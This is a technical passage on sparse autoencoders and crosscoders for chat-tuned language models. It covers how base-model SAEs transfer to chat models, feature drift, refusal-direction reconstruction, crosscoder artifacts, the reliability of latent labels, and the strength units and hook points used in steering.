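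The chat-model SAEs, like the base-model SAEs, were trained on text that contained no replies. The results therefore show that changing the model's weights worsens reconstruction only slightly when the text is unfamiliar to both SAEs. An SAE trained on the chat model's own replies, as in Gemma Scope 2, might have beaten the base-model SAEs by more.

Gemma 2 2B had no chat-model SAEs to compare with, but its base-model SAEs reconstructed the chat version's activations well on user prompts. The failure on Gemma 1 2B therefore doesn't seem to be due to the model's small size.

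### Failures at the last layer

All the tests so far used one or a few layers, mostly near the middle of the model. He et al. tested every layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with the base-model residual SAEs from Llama Scope. They tested both SAE widths at each layer on 4,000 conversations from WildChat, a collection of chats between users and ChatGPT.

Only the two SAEs at layer 31, the last layer, did significantly worse on the chat model in delta loss or L0. At layer 15, the wider SAE raised the loss by 0.162 on the base model and 0.090 on the chat model, with the same L0. He and colleagues warn that this doesn't mean the SAE suits the chat model better. The conversations may be easier to predict from imperfectly reconstructed activations.

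The test didn't include SAEs trained on the chat model, so we can't tell how much better a dedicated SAE would have done at the other 31 layers. The replies in WildChat also came from ChatGPT, so Llama was processing another model's answers instead of generating its own. An SAE that partly undoes Llama's post-training would lose less on such text than on Llama's own answers.

In *DLM-Scope*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) found a similar failure in a different kind of model, the diffusion language model Dream-7B. It starts with masked positions and fills them in over several steps, and each position can draw on text to both its left and its right. They trained SAEs with identical settings on the base and instruction-tuned versions of Dream-7B, then spliced both sets of SAEs into the instruction-tuned version at six depths.

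At layers 1, 5, 10, 14 and 23, the two SAEs had almost the same effect. At layer 27, the deepest, the base-model SAE raised the loss much more. This pattern held both on masked text and when the model generated 30-token replies to instructions.

Splicing an SAE into the early layers of Dream-7B can lower the model's loss, so delta loss there doesn't measure damage alone. This weakens the evidence from the agreement at the shallow layers. The failure at layer 27 is more convincing, because an SAE trained on the instruction-tuned model did much better at the same layer.

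The gap between the two SAEs must come from changes in the activations that matter for the output. The model converts the last layer's residual stream into predictions almost directly, so no later layer can compensate for a bad reconstruction, but this applies to both SAEs and can't explain why one does much worse. Such changes are plausible at the last layer, where the changes from all earlier layers have accumulated and where post-training has to produce a different choice of words. Wang and colleagues suggest that the base-model SAE lacks directions that the tuned model needs for following instructions.

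The failure may not begin at the last layer in every model. Wang and colleagues did not test Dream-7B between layers 23 and 27, so the failure could begin at any layer after 23. In Llama, where the test covered every layer, a user can avoid the failure by choosing the SAE for layer 30 instead of 31.

### The value of training on conversations

*Training Superior Sparse Autoencoders for Instruct Models* (Li, Ye and colleagues, 2025) proposes a training method called FAST (Finetuning-aligned Sequential Training). It reports a reconstruction error of 0.65 on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, compared with 5.20 and 1.51 for two baselines. This gap would show a serious failure of transfer, contrary to the evidence above, if the baselines were base-model SAEs.

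They weren't. Li and colleagues trained all three SAEs on the instruction-tuned model's activations, with about 41 million tokens each. The schemes differ only in the text and how they cut it:

| Scheme | Training text | How the text reaches the model |
|---|---|---|
| Block training, pretraining data | The Pile | Joined together, then cut into blocks of 2,048 tokens |
| Block training, chat data | Conversations with template tokens | Joined together, then cut into blocks of 2,048 tokens |
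| FAST | The same conversations | One conversation at a time, up to 8,192 tokens |

The reported errors are base-2 logarithms of the squared error, which is why many other values in the paper are negative. They come from a ReLU SAE at layer 18 and cover only special tokens, meaning the template markers and the words "user" and "assistant". *Breaking the Block* (Li, Ye and colleagues, 2025), a revised version of the paper, does call the error "log-scaled".

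Converting the logarithms back to squared errors gives a clearer comparison for the same SAEs:

| Scheme | Squared error, all tokens | Squared error, special tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Block training, pretraining data | 4.01 | 36.7 |
| Block training, chat data | 2.78 | 2.85 |
| FAST | 2.62 | 1.57 |

The SAE trained on The Pile has about 23 times the error of the FAST SAE on special tokens, but only about 1.5 times the error across all tokens. The largest gap therefore comes from the chat template, and a user who masks its special tokens would avoid much of the extra error.

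Most of the improvement comes from using chat data. Replacing The Pile with it lowers the error across all tokens by 31%, and processing each conversation separately lowers it by another 6%. On special tokens, the first change reduces the error 13-fold and the second reduces it a further 1.8-fold.

The first-token problem may explain part of the special-token gap. Qwen's template opens with a marker, so in FAST this marker is always the first token and can have an outlier activation. In block training, most copies of the marker come later in a block, where their activations are probably more ordinary. The Llama results only partly support this explanation. Llama's BOS token isn't on the list of special tokens, and the corresponding gap for ReLU SAEs at layer 18 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is just 3.2-fold. But the gap for JumpReLU SAEs at the same layer is 32-fold, so first tokens can't fully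 explain it.

In *Breaking the Block*, Li and colleagues argue that keeping conversations separate helps because joining them adds noise to the gradients that train the SAE. The model was fine-tuned on complete conversations, but joining conversations lets it attend to unrelated text in the same context.

This benefit varies widely. For JumpReLU SAEs at the same layer of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, FAST's error across all tokens is about a fifth of that for block training on chat data. For one JumpReLU SAE at layer 4 of Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, FAST's error is 25 times that of block training on The Pile. SAEs of one type share the same sparsity penalty but may differ in L0, so some of the differences in error could come from SAEs using more or fewer latents.

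FAST also produced more latents with a clear meaning, according to ratings by GPT-4o. For Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, 27 of 128 sampled latents (21.1%) from the FAST SAE received one of the two highest scores, compared with 9 of 128 (7.0%) for block training on The Pile and 13 of 128 (10.2%) for block training on conversations.

FAST doesn't contradict the transfer results, because the 2024 tests varied the model and the FAST tests varied the training text, each holding the other fixed. The results agree where they overlap. The 2024 SAE trained on Mistral 7B Instruct also did much worse on replies than on The Pile, even though it was tested on the same model it was trained on.

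When choosing between existing SAEs, the training text therefore matters as well as the model. An SAE trained on the chat model with web text may be only slightly better than a base-model SAE at reconstructing replies. Neither group tested an SAE trained on conversations run through the base model. For a model like Mistral, such an SAE might reconstruct the chat version's replies better than one trained on the chat model with web text.

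## What latents mean after fine-tuning

A latent's label is a short description of the text that activates it, usually based on examples run through the base model. A low FVU on the chat model shows that the SAE can still reconstruct that model's activations accurately, but each latent may now respond to text that its label doesn't describe.

### Wrong labels with an unchanged error

Suppose an SAE has two latents with directions (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), which people have labelled "legal text" and "recipes". Neither latent covers the third dimension. In this example, fine-tuning makes the two latents exchange roles:

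| Text | Base model's activation | Active latent | Chat model's activation | Active latent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contract | (3, 0, 0.5) | "Legal text" | (0, 3, 0.5) | "Recipes" |
| Recipe | (0, 3, 0.5) | "Recipes" | (3, 0, 0.5) | "Legal text" |

Both labels are now wrong, even though the squared error is 0.25 for every activation, L0 is 1 and FVU is 0.5/9 ≈ 0.056 in both models. Delta loss needn't change either, because the reconstructions are as close to the real activations as before.

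A complete exchange is unlikely in practice because later layers depend on the old directions. But a latent can keep its old role and also start activating in new contexts or at a different strength. If the chat model's activation for a contract were (6, 0, 0.5), the label would still be right, but a cutoff chosen on the base model might no longer work.

A latent can also activate for a concept that the dictionary lacks. Suppose fine-tuning adds a concept with the direction (0.8, 0.6, 0). At strength 5 it produces the activation (4, 3, 0), which the SAE reconstructs exactly, with "legal text" at 4 and "recipes" at 3. The user sees two familiar labels, both unrelated to the text.

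### Measuring drift

*Feature Drift* (Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues, 2026) defines "feature drift" as systematic changes in when and how strongly existing latents activate after fine-tuning. They propose that drift is why base-model SAEs work on chat models. On this view, fine-tuning mostly recombines concepts the base model already has.

The study trained TopK SAEs with 65,536 latents and K = 100 on the base versions of six models, two sizes each of Gemma 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. The SAEs read activations at roughly 35%, 55% and 75% of each model's depth, such as layers 11, 18 and 24 of Llama 3.1 8B. The study therefore doesn't cover the last layers, where base-model SAEs have failed in other tests.

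FVU rose by about 5% when the text changed from web pages to conversations, and by another 2–3% when the chat model replaced the base model. It was about 9% higher than for SAEs trained on the chat models and conversations. The paper doesn't specify whether these are relative increases or percentage points. FVU hardly rose for the Qwen models, which the researchers attribute to the large amount of conversation in Qwen's base training data.

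To measure drift, they ran 10 million tokens of web text through both versions of each model. They kept only the tokens where the cosine similarity between the two activations was below 0.9. These made up 13.0% of tokens at the early layers, 17.1% at the middle layers and 12.7% at the late layers, taking the median across models. For these tokens they computed two ratios:

$$\text{ER} = \frac{\lVert \mathbf{x}_{\text{chat}} - \text{SAE}(\mathbf{x}_{\text{chat}}) \rVert^2}{\lVert \mathbf{x}_{\text{chat}} - \mathbf{x}_{\text{base}} \rVert^2}, \qquad \text{IR} = \frac{|F_{\text{base}} \cap F_{\text{chat}}|}{|F_{\text{base}} \cup F_{\text{chat}}|}.$$

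The explained ratio (ER) compares the SAE's error on the chat activation with the distance between the chat and base activations. It was between 0.3 and 0.7, so the SAE's reconstruction was closer to the chat activation than the base activation was. The intersection ratio (IR), which compares the sets of latents active in the base and chat models, was between 0.1 and 0.5.

Galichin and colleagues don't count how many of the 65,536 latents drift, but we can convert IR into a number of latents per token. Each set contains 100 latents, so if the two sets share m, IR is m/(200 − m). An IR of 0.1 means about 18 shared latents and 0.5 means about 67, so roughly 33 to 82 of the 100 active latents on the selected tokens were different after fine-tuning.

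That figure may overstate the effect of fine-tuning, because IR gives the weakest active latents as much weight as the strongest, and small changes in the input can replace the weakest ones. The study has no comparison with equally large changes unrelated to fine-tuning, so we can't tell how much of the turnover comes from weak latents being replaced in this way. The selected tokens are also the ones where the two models differ most.

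An ER below 1 is weaker evidence than it looks. Two unit vectors with a cosine similarity of 0.9 have a squared distance of 0.2, so an SAE with an ordinary squared error of 0.1 would have an ER below 0.5 on every selected token, whatever its latents now represent. Together, the two ratios show that the old dictionary still covers the new activations, using a partly different set of latents. They don't show whether a latent has kept its meaning in a new context or stands in for something else.

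Latents can also change a lot when the activations look nearly the same. In *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, Chopra (2026) fine-tuned the chat version of Gemma 3 1B separately on four tasks and passed the activations from before and after fine-tuning through the same Gemma Scope 2 SAEs. The table gives cosine similarities at the end of fine-tuning, using SAEs with 262,144 latents.

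| Fine-tuning task | Activations, layer 7 | Activations, layer 22 | Latents, layer 7 | Latents, layer 22 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logical inference | 0.996 | 0.960 | 0.874 | 0.557 |
| Mathematics | 0.996 | 0.968 | 0.894 | 0.708 |
| Refusing harmful requests | 0.998 | 0.980 | 0.898 | 0.707 |
| Calling tools | 0.999 | 0.976 | 0.949 | 0.873 |

A component shared by all tokens probably explains part of the gap. For example, the vectors (10, 1, 0) and (10, 0, 1) have a cosine similarity of 0.99, but after subtracting the shared (10, 0, 0) they are perpendicular. The SAE's decoder bias can account for such a shared component, so the latents mostly represent what is left, where the two models differ more.

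A very wide SAE may also have several latents with nearly the same direction, so a small change in the activation could switch which one is active without really changing the meaning. That can't be the whole explanation, because Chopra saw the same pattern in an SAE with only 16,384 latents.

The change may be concentrated in a few latents. *SAE as a Crystal Ball* (2026) reports that fine-tuning Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on a mathematics dataset mainly shifted a small subset of latents at layer 25. This is compatible with Chopra's low cosine similarities, because a few strongly active latents can dominate the cosine. After narrow fine-tuning, most labels may therefore still be usable, but the least reliable labels are those of the latents that changed most, which are usually the ones a user wants to interpret.

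### The refusal direction

Refusal makes a good test case because researchers have a direction to compare the latents with. They take the average activation at the end of harmful instructions and subtract the average at the end of harmless ones. Removing this "refusal direction" from a chat model's activations largely stops the model from refusing, and adding it makes the model refuse harmless requests. If an SAE's dictionary includes the concept of refusal, one or a few latents should be enough to reconstruct the direction.

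Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues, who also ran the 2024 transfer tests, trained two ReLU SAEs on the middle layer of Qwen 1.5 0.5B Chat for *SAEs are highly dataset dependent* (2024). Each had 32,768 latents and was trained on 400 million tokens, one on The Pile and the other on conversations from LMSYS-Chat-1M. Both datasets had Qwen's chat formatting, so the main difference was the text itself.

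On conversations, the Pile SAE explained 75.4% of the variance and the conversation SAE 81.2%. The difference was much larger for the refusal direction. The researchers ranked each SAE's latents by how differently they activated on harmful and harmless instructions, then used linear regression to fit the refusal direction with the top k. The Pile SAE needed more than 32 latents to fit it better than the conversation SAE did with one.

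The top latents also differed in what they seemed to represent. In the conversation SAE, the top two activated on control tokens at the end of harmful requests, just before a refusal. In the Pile SAE, the top latent often activated at the end of the assistant's replies, and the second activated on newlines, often in text about chemistry. A user who relied on the second latent's label might conclude that the model was representing chemistry when it was about to refuse.

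The Pile SAE had a latent related to harm, but it responded to words like "bomb" and "terrorists" rather than to requests that the model would refuse. Kissane and colleagues suggest that harmful instructions are too rare in web text to justify one of the SAE's 32,768 latents, while harmful words are more common.

They also trained SAEs on the base model. The base-model SAE trained on conversations reconstructed the chat model's refusal direction better than the chat-model SAE trained on The Pile, so for this concept, at least, the training text mattered more than the model. This evidence comes from one small model, with one SAE for each combination of model and training text. However, the project began with a similar observation in Gemma 2 2B, where a Gemma Scope SAE needed many latents to represent refusal.

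Galichin and colleagues used their own base-model SAE at layer 15 of Gemma 2 2B. They ranked its latents by how much more they activated on harmful instructions than on harmless ones, once using the chat model's activations and once using the base model's. They could reconstruct the refusal direction with a cosine similarity of 0.51 from the top 64 latents in the chat-model ranking, but only 0.34 from the top 64 in the base-model ranking. The two sets of 64 shared only five latents.

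They interpret this as drift, meaning that chat training made existing latents respond to harmful requests. Interventions with the chat-selected latents support a link to refusal. But 64 latents fit the direction with a cosine similarity of 0.51, which leaves 74% of its squared length unexplained. (64 random directions in a 2,304-dimensional space would give about 0.17.) This result is also consistent with Kissane and colleagues' explanation that the dictionary has no latent for refusal and many others stand in for it. Both explanations can be partly right.

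The small overlap between the lists may not be due to fine-tuning alone. The chat model received each instruction in its chat template, while the base model received it as plain text followed by a newline. The researchers read activations at the last token before the reply, so the two models' activations came from different contexts. Running the chat model on the plain format as well would show how much of the difference comes from the template.

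*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) finds that different kinds of refusal have different directions, although adding any of them has a similar effect. A refusal direction averaged over several kinds of harmful request could therefore need several latents to represent it, even in a good SAE. *Finding Features Causally Upstream of Refusal* uses gradients to find interpretable earlier-layer directions that contribute to refusal, so it doesn't need a single latent that represents refusal.

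### Latents that seem to exist only in the chat model

A crosscoder can compare two models directly. It is similar to an SAE, but this kind takes activations from the base and chat models on the same token and computes one shared set of latent values, f. Each latent has a separate decoder direction for each model:

$$\hat{\mathbf{x}}_{\text{base}} = \sum_j f_j\,\mathbf{d}_j^{\text{base}} + \mathbf{b}_{\text{base}}, \qquad \hat{\mathbf{x}}_{\text{chat}} = \sum_j f_j\,\mathbf{d}_j^{\text{chat}} + \mathbf{b}_{\text{chat}}.$$

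If a latent helps to reconstruct only the chat model's activations, its base decoder direction should shrink to zero. Anthropic researchers introduced this comparison in 2024, using the score

$$\Delta_j = \frac{1}{2}\left(1 + \frac{\lVert \mathbf{d}_j^{\text{chat}} \rVert - \lVert \mathbf{d}_j^{\text{base}} \rVert}{\max\left(\lVert \mathbf{d}_j^{\text{chat}} \rVert, \lVert \mathbf{d}_j^{\text{base}} \rVert\right)}\right).$$

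A latent's score is 1 if its base direction has length zero, 0 if its chat direction does, and 0.5 if the lengths are equal. In crosscoders trained on base and chat models, many latents scored close to 1, which suggested that chat training had created new concepts.

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, showed that the training objective can produce such latents even when the concept exists in both models. The original crosscoder adds an L1 penalty to the reconstruction error, which grows with the size of each latent's contribution:

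$$\mu \sum_j f_j\left(\lVert \mathbf{d}_j^{\text{base}} \rVert + \lVert \mathbf{d}_j^{\text{chat}} \rVert\right).$$

Suppose a latent has value 1, the penalty weight μ is 0.3, and the concept has strength 1 in the chat model and 0.1 in the base model. Keeping a base direction of length 0.1 adds 0.03 to the penalty, while dropping it adds only 0.01 to the squared error. Training therefore sets the base direction to zero, and the latent looks exclusive to the chat model. Minder and colleagues call this complete shrinkage.

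The penalty can also let a shared concept split into two latents, a problem called latent decoupling. Suppose a concept has the same strength in both models. One shared latent with value 4 and two directions of length 1 has a penalty of 4μ(1 + 1) = 8μ. A chat-only latent and a base-only latent, each with value 4 and one direction of length 1, also have a total penalty of 4μ + 4μ = 8μ. The two solutions score equally on the objective, although the second makes a shared concept look like two concepts, each exclusive to one model.

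To detect both problems, Minder and colleagues developed latent scaling. They take a latent's chat direction and find the multiplier β that best fits the base model's activations, then do the same for the chat model's:

$$\beta_j^{\text{base}} = \underset{\beta}{\arg\min} \sum_i \left\lVert \beta f_j(x_i)\,\mathbf{d}_j^{\text{chat}} - \mathbf{x}_{\text{base}}(x_i) \right\rVert^2, \qquad \nu_j = \frac{\beta_j^{\text{base}}}{\beta_j^{\text{chat}}}.$$

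The ratio ν is near 0 for a concept found only in the chat model and near 1 for a concept equally present in both models. Fitting the base model's reconstruction error instead of its activations tests for complete shrinkage. Fitting the base model's reconstruction tests whether other latents already represent the concept, as in latent decoupling.

They then trained crosscoders with BatchTopK, which limits the number of active latents and doesn't penalize their size. BatchTopK favours one shared latent over two exclusive ones because the shared latent counts only once toward the limit. The table compares the two methods on five pairs of models. A latent is classed as exclusive to the fine-tuned model if its score is at least 0.9, and as falsely exclusive if its ratio is also above 0.6.

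| Fine-tuned model, compared with its starting model | L1: exclusive latents | L1: false | BatchTopK: exclusive latents | BatchTopK: false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, chat | 3,176 | 67.1% | 134 | 0.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, chat | 2,442 | 49.5% | 97 | 13.4% |
| Llama 3.2 1B, chat | 1,844 | 58.1% | 17 | 11.8% |
| Qwen 1.5B, reasoning | 59 | 98.3% | 0 | |
| Gemma 2 2B chat, medicine | 246 | 95.5% | 0 | |

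Between about half and nearly all of the supposedly exclusive latents in the L1 crosscoders were artifacts. The BatchTopK crosscoder found 134 exclusive latents in Gemma, only about 0.2% of its 73,728. Many have a clear meaning, such as harmful requests, questions about the model's own experiences, or false statements by the user. About 40% activate mainly on chat template tokens.

The number of latents counted as exclusive depends heavily on the cutoff. A cutoff of 0.9 includes latents whose base direction is up to a fifth as long as their chat direction. Among the 3,176 highest-scoring latents from each Gemma crosscoder, Minder and colleagues found that 979 from BatchTopK and 201 from L1 had error and reconstruction ratios both below 0.4. BatchTopK therefore removed latents that only appeared specific to the chat model and also found more that were.

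BatchTopK may still miss some chat-only latents. In an example from the paper, a shared latent lowers the error by 0.6 in each model, for a total of 1.2, while a chat-only latent lowers it by 1.0 in the chat model. BatchTopK therefore chooses the shared latent, although the chat-only one would reveal more about chat training. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) proposes reserving some latents for each model by fixing their directions for the other model at zero.

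A latent that is truly exclusive to the chat model may still represent an old concept that now activates in different contexts, and Minder and colleagues point out that their method can't distinguish this from a new concept. In the L1 crosscoder, they found 109 pairs in which a chat-only latent and a base-only latent had nearly the same direction. In about 60% of these pairs, the two latents activated mainly in different contexts. Some of these pairs look like drift, where both models have the same direction but use it for different text.

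The score can also class a latent as shared when its two directions point different ways, because it compares only their lengths. *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models* (2026) reports many latents that the score would class as shared although their two directions were almost perpendicular. It compared two quite different models, so the problem is probably smaller between a base model and its chat version, but the cosine similarity of the two directions is easy to check.

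Crosscoders also miss much of what distinguishes the models. A follow-up post, *What We Learned Trying to Diff Base and Chat Models*, put base-model activations into the later layers of the chat model and measured how far the predictions were from the chat model's own. Adding the difference that the crosscoder captured to those activations closed 60% of the gap. An SAE trained directly on the differences between chat and base activations closed 88%.

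### Reusing labels on a chat model

Most labels come from showing a language model the texts that most strongly activate a latent and asking what those texts have in common. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) calls this method correlational because it finds the contexts in which a latent activates but not what the latent does in the model. Drift changes those contexts, so it can make a label wrong even if the latent's direction stays the same.

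A latent's label can become inaccurate when the text changes, even if fine-tuning hasn't changed what the latent activates on. Suppose a latent activates on both chemistry text and the ends of harmful requests. In a sample of web text, it activates 980 times on chemistry and 20 times on harmful requests, so it is labeled "chemistry". If a sample of conversations has a tenth as much chemistry and 50 times as many harmful requests as the web sample, the latent activates 98 times on chemistry and 1,000 times on harmful requests, and the label describes only about 9% of its activations.

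Some labels were wrong before any fine-tuning. *SAEExplainer* (2026) gives two examples from Neuronpedia. One latent's label was about web development instructions, but texts written to match the label didn't activate the latent, which responds to text about the programming language Dart. Another latent's label was about third-person singular verbs, but it responds to the word "Hates" in film titles. A label that fails on a chat model therefore doesn't prove drift unless someone has also checked it on the base model.

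This matters for studies that use old labels to describe what fine-tuning changed. Chopra took Neuronpedia labels for the latents most affected by fine-tuning and had a language model sort them into categories such as safety, code and reasoning. Some labels seemed unrelated to the training task, and Chopra takes this as a sign that fine-tuning disturbs unrelated concepts. The same result would also appear if fine-tuning had changed what those latents represent, or if their labels had always been inaccurate. Looking at the text that activates the latents after fine-tuning would help distinguish these explanations.

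Searching for the latents that change most doesn't always find interpretable ones either. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* identified meaningful latents this way with a base-model SAE, but when Minder and colleagues tried a similar search on the chat version of Gemma 2 2B, the latents they found were not interpretable. Their possible explanations include template tokens, an SAE that was too small or undertrained, and too large a difference between the two models.

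Labels are least trustworthy at template tokens, which are rare in the text that most labels are based on. A researcher who finds a latent active at the end of a user's message should look for new examples from conversations before relying on its label.

Relabelling a whole dictionary takes a lot of work, but a user can recheck only the few latents that matter for a result. For each one, the user can run the examples its label was based on through the base and chat models to see whether fine-tuning has changed its response to them. The user can also collect new examples from the chat model's conversations to see what else activates the latent. If the old examples still activate it strongly but most of the new ones are about something else, the old label is incomplete, and the user needs a new one for conversations.

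## Effects on interventions

Researchers also use SAEs to change a model's activations while it runs, either to steer its behaviour or to find out what a latent does. A mismatch can then change the model's output as well as how the user interprets the model. The risk depends on whether the method uses the whole SAE or only one column of its decoder.

### Three ways to write to the model

Let **x** be the original activation, **x̂** the SAE's reconstruction and **e** = **x** − **x̂** the reconstruction error. Latent j has the value f_j and the decoder column **d**_j. The user can replace the whole activation with its reconstruction, as in splicing:

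$$\mathbf{x}_{\text{new}} = \hat{\mathbf{x}} = \mathbf{x} - \mathbf{e}.$$

They can add a multiple α of one decoder column:

$$\mathbf{x}_{\text{new}} = \mathbf{x} + \alpha\,\mathbf{d}_j.$$

Or they can set one latent to a chosen value c, which is also called clamping:

$$\mathbf{x}_{\text{new}} = \mathbf{x} + (c - f_j)\,\mathbf{d}_j.$$

Anthropic's researchers steered Claude 3 Sonnet by clamping latents in a 2024 article in their online series, the Transformer Circuits Thread. The formula comes from changing the latent's value, decoding, and adding the reconstruction error back:

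$$\underbrace{\hat{\mathbf{x}} + (c - f_j)\,\mathbf{d}_j}_{\text{decoded with the new value}} + \;\mathbf{e} = \mathbf{x} + (c - f_j)\,\mathbf{d}_j.$$

With the reconstruction error **e** added back, setting a latent to its current value (c equal to that value) leaves the activation unchanged, however bad the reconstruction is. Code that leaves out **e** also replaces the activation with its reconstruction, so a change in behaviour may come from the reconstruction error rather than the change to the latent.

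| Mismatch | Replacing **x** | Adding α**d**_j | Setting latent j |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong input scale | Wrong reconstruction | Affects only the meaning of α | Wrong f_j |
| Wrong activation rule | Extra or missing latents | No effect | Wrong f_j if the rule affects latent j |
| Wrong hook point | Wrong reconstruction | Direction may have no meaning there | Wrong f_j and wrong direction |
| Outlier token | Can destroy the attention sink | Small change relative to the outlier | f_j may be very large |
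| Fine-tuned host model | Removes what the dictionary lacks | Direction may have a new effect | The same, and f_j may have drifted |

Adding a latent's decoder direction to the activations is the intervention most robust to these mismatches, because it never uses the encoder. Setting a latent to a chosen value uses the encoder only to compute that latent's current value.

Encoder errors matter most when the user removes a latent by setting it to zero. Suppose the latent's correct value is 4. If the SAE's input is too small, the latent may be inactive, so the edit changes nothing and the user concludes that the latent has no effect on the model. If the input is too large and the encoder returns 17, the edit subtracts 17**d**_j instead of 4**d**_j and pushes the activation far in the direction of −**d**_j.

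The same errors hardly matter for strong steering, because setting a latent to a value far above its normal range is almost the same as adding a fixed multiple of **d**_j. With a target of 300, the correct edit adds 296**d**_j, and the two faulty readings would change this to 300**d**_j or 283**d**_j.

### Units of steering strength

A steering strength means little unless the user knows the size of the activations. Suppose the residual stream of Gemma 2 2B has a typical norm of 200 at some layer, and someone recommends α = 10 for a decoder column of length 1. That value could apply to raw activations or to activations scaled under either of the two conventions that use a single constant.

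| Units of α | Typical norm in those units | Length added to the raw activation | Share of the typical norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw activations | 200 | 10 | 5% |
| Mean norm √d | 48 | 42 | 21% |
| Unit mean squared norm | 1 | 2,000 | 1,000% |

The same numerical strength is probably too weak to notice in the first row but overwhelms the activation in the last row. To convert a strength from training units to raw units, the user multiplies it by the scaling constant C.

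A better measure is the length of the added vector relative to a typical activation:

$$r = \frac{|\alpha|\,\lVert \mathbf{d}_j \rVert}{\text{median}\,\lVert \mathbf{x} \rVert}.$$

This ratio is the same in every single-constant convention, and it accounts for decoder columns of different lengths. Using the median keeps a few outliers from inflating the denominator. If **d**_j is perpendicular to **x**, r = 0.5 turns the activation by about 27°.

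Published steering strengths are rarely given relative to the scale of the model's activations. *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects* (Duan, 2026) added decoder columns with α = 1 in GPT-2 small, Pythia-70M, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B. At layer 6 of GPT-2 small, two activations are typically about 82 apart (Lee and Heimersheim, 2024, *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*), so a push of length 1 is tiny. In Llama 3.1 8B, activation norms are roughly equal to the layer number, so the same push is about 6% of the norm at layer 16, where Duan applied it.

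Even within Llama, setting α = 1 produced interventions of different sizes for different latents, because the SAEs' decoder columns differ in length. Column length had a rank correlation of 0.73 with the size of the effect on the output.

Duan also measured how consistently each latent changed the output across contexts, on a scale where 1 means the change was always in the same direction. The averages were above 0.8 in Pythia and around 0.2 in Gemma and Llama. Differences in relative strength could explain part of this gap, but the models and SAEs also differ in other ways. Duan lists the use of a single main strength as a limitation.

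Fixed ranges have the same problem. The documentation page *Feature Steering*, for a tool that adds decoder directions to the residual stream, describes strengths of 5 to 50 as moderate. At layer 7 of Llama 3.1 8B, the mean activation norm is about 6, so a strength of 50 would be more than eight times as large.

Some researchers instead state intervention strength as a multiple of the latent's highest observed value. That value depends on the text they searched. *Applying Sparse Autoencoders to Unlearn Knowledge in Language Models* (Farrell, Lau and Conmy, 2024) describes a latent for evolution and natural selection that reached 10.88 on biology questions but only 2.6 on ordinary web text. "Five times the maximum" would be about 54 with the first figure and 13 with the second.

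Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026), in *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, use yet another unit. They define the coefficient k as a multiple of the latent's current output, which gives

$$\mathbf{x}_{\text{new}} = \mathbf{x} + k f_j\,\mathbf{d}_j$$

if the code keeps the reconstruction error. Read literally, this does nothing on tokens where the latent is inactive. But with a latent about lists and k = 15, the prompt "Photosynthesis is characterized by" led to a labelled list. The latent may have been weakly active on that prompt, or the steering tool may really have added a fixed amount.

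Ronge and colleagues steered Llama 3.1 8B with the Llama Scope SAEs and found that steering worked best in the middle layers. In early layers it tended to make the output chaotic, and in late layers it had little influence. If the tool added a vector of the same length at every layer, part of this pattern could come from differences in activation norm. A vector of length 10 is about three times the activation norm at layer 3 but a third of it at layer 29.

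Relative strength is a useful starting point, but no single value works everywhere. In one test on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, the best strength for a latent about the Eiffel Tower was about half the typical activation norm. Anthropic had used five to ten times a latent's maximum on Claude. In the Llama test, that range would have been about 1.6 to 3.2 times the norm, and strengths that high almost always produced gibberish. The best value also depended on the prompt. A strength of 11 produced gibberish when the user asked the model who it was, but worked when the user asked for business ideas. For the business ideas prompt, a strength of 8 had no obvious effect.

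### Writing at a different hook point

A decoder column is a direction in the activation space at the hook point where the SAE was trained. The residual stream is similar enough at neighbouring layers that the direction keeps some meaning a layer or two away, but adding it there has a different effect. If the user adds it one block too late, the block in between has already run without it.

Setting a latent is more sensitive to this mismatch, because the user calculates (c − f_j) from one vector and adds it to another. Suppose a latent has the value 4 at the output of block 12, and the user wants to set it to 10. If they add 6**d**_j at the output of block 13, and that block has already raised the activation's component along **d**_j by 3, the component becomes 13. If the user wants to remove the latent, the edit comes after block 13 has already used the component.

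Replacement does the most damage here. Writing a reconstruction of block 12's output over the output of block 13 deletes everything block 13 added.

In Gemma 2's MLPs, adding a latent's direction on the wrong side of the closing normalization changes both the direction and the strength of the edit. Take the earlier toy example, where the MLP output is (3, 4), the gains are 2 and 0.5, and the normalized output is (1.70, 0.57). A Gemma Scope MLP latent with the direction (1, 0) should be added after the normalization, so α = 3 should give (4.70, 0.57). If the user adds it before the normalization, the MLP output becomes (6, 4) and the normalized output becomes (2.35, 0.39). The first dimension rises by 0.66 instead of 3, and the second falls instead of staying at 0.57.

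Raising α doesn't solve this, because the normalization limits the length of its output. In this example, the first dimension cannot exceed 2.83, however large α is. A user who sees a weak effect and keeps raising α will eventually replace the MLP's output with a single fixed vector.

With transcoders, reading and writing at different hook points is correct. The user calculates f_j from the MLP's input and adds (c − f_j)**d**_j to its output.

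Centring the weights in a LayerNorm model hardly affects interventions that just add a steering vector, because LayerNorm removes the mean anyway. It matters more when setting a latent to a chosen value, because centring can change the latent's activation, f_j.

### Writing to the first token

Many steering scripts edit activations at every position, including the first. Plain addition barely affects the outlier activation at the first position because its norm is so large. If ordinary activations have norm 100 and the outlier has norm 3,000, adding a perpendicular vector of norm 50 turns an ordinary activation by 27° and the outlier by only 1°. The attention sink should therefore persist unless it is unusually sensitive to the added direction.

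Setting a latent can change the outlier much more, because the encoder may return a very large value for that latent. Suppose a user who wants more of a concept sets its latent to 50 at every position, and the encoder returns 1,200 at the first. The edit then subtracts 1,150**d**_j, more than a third of the outlier's length, at the one position that many heads rely on.

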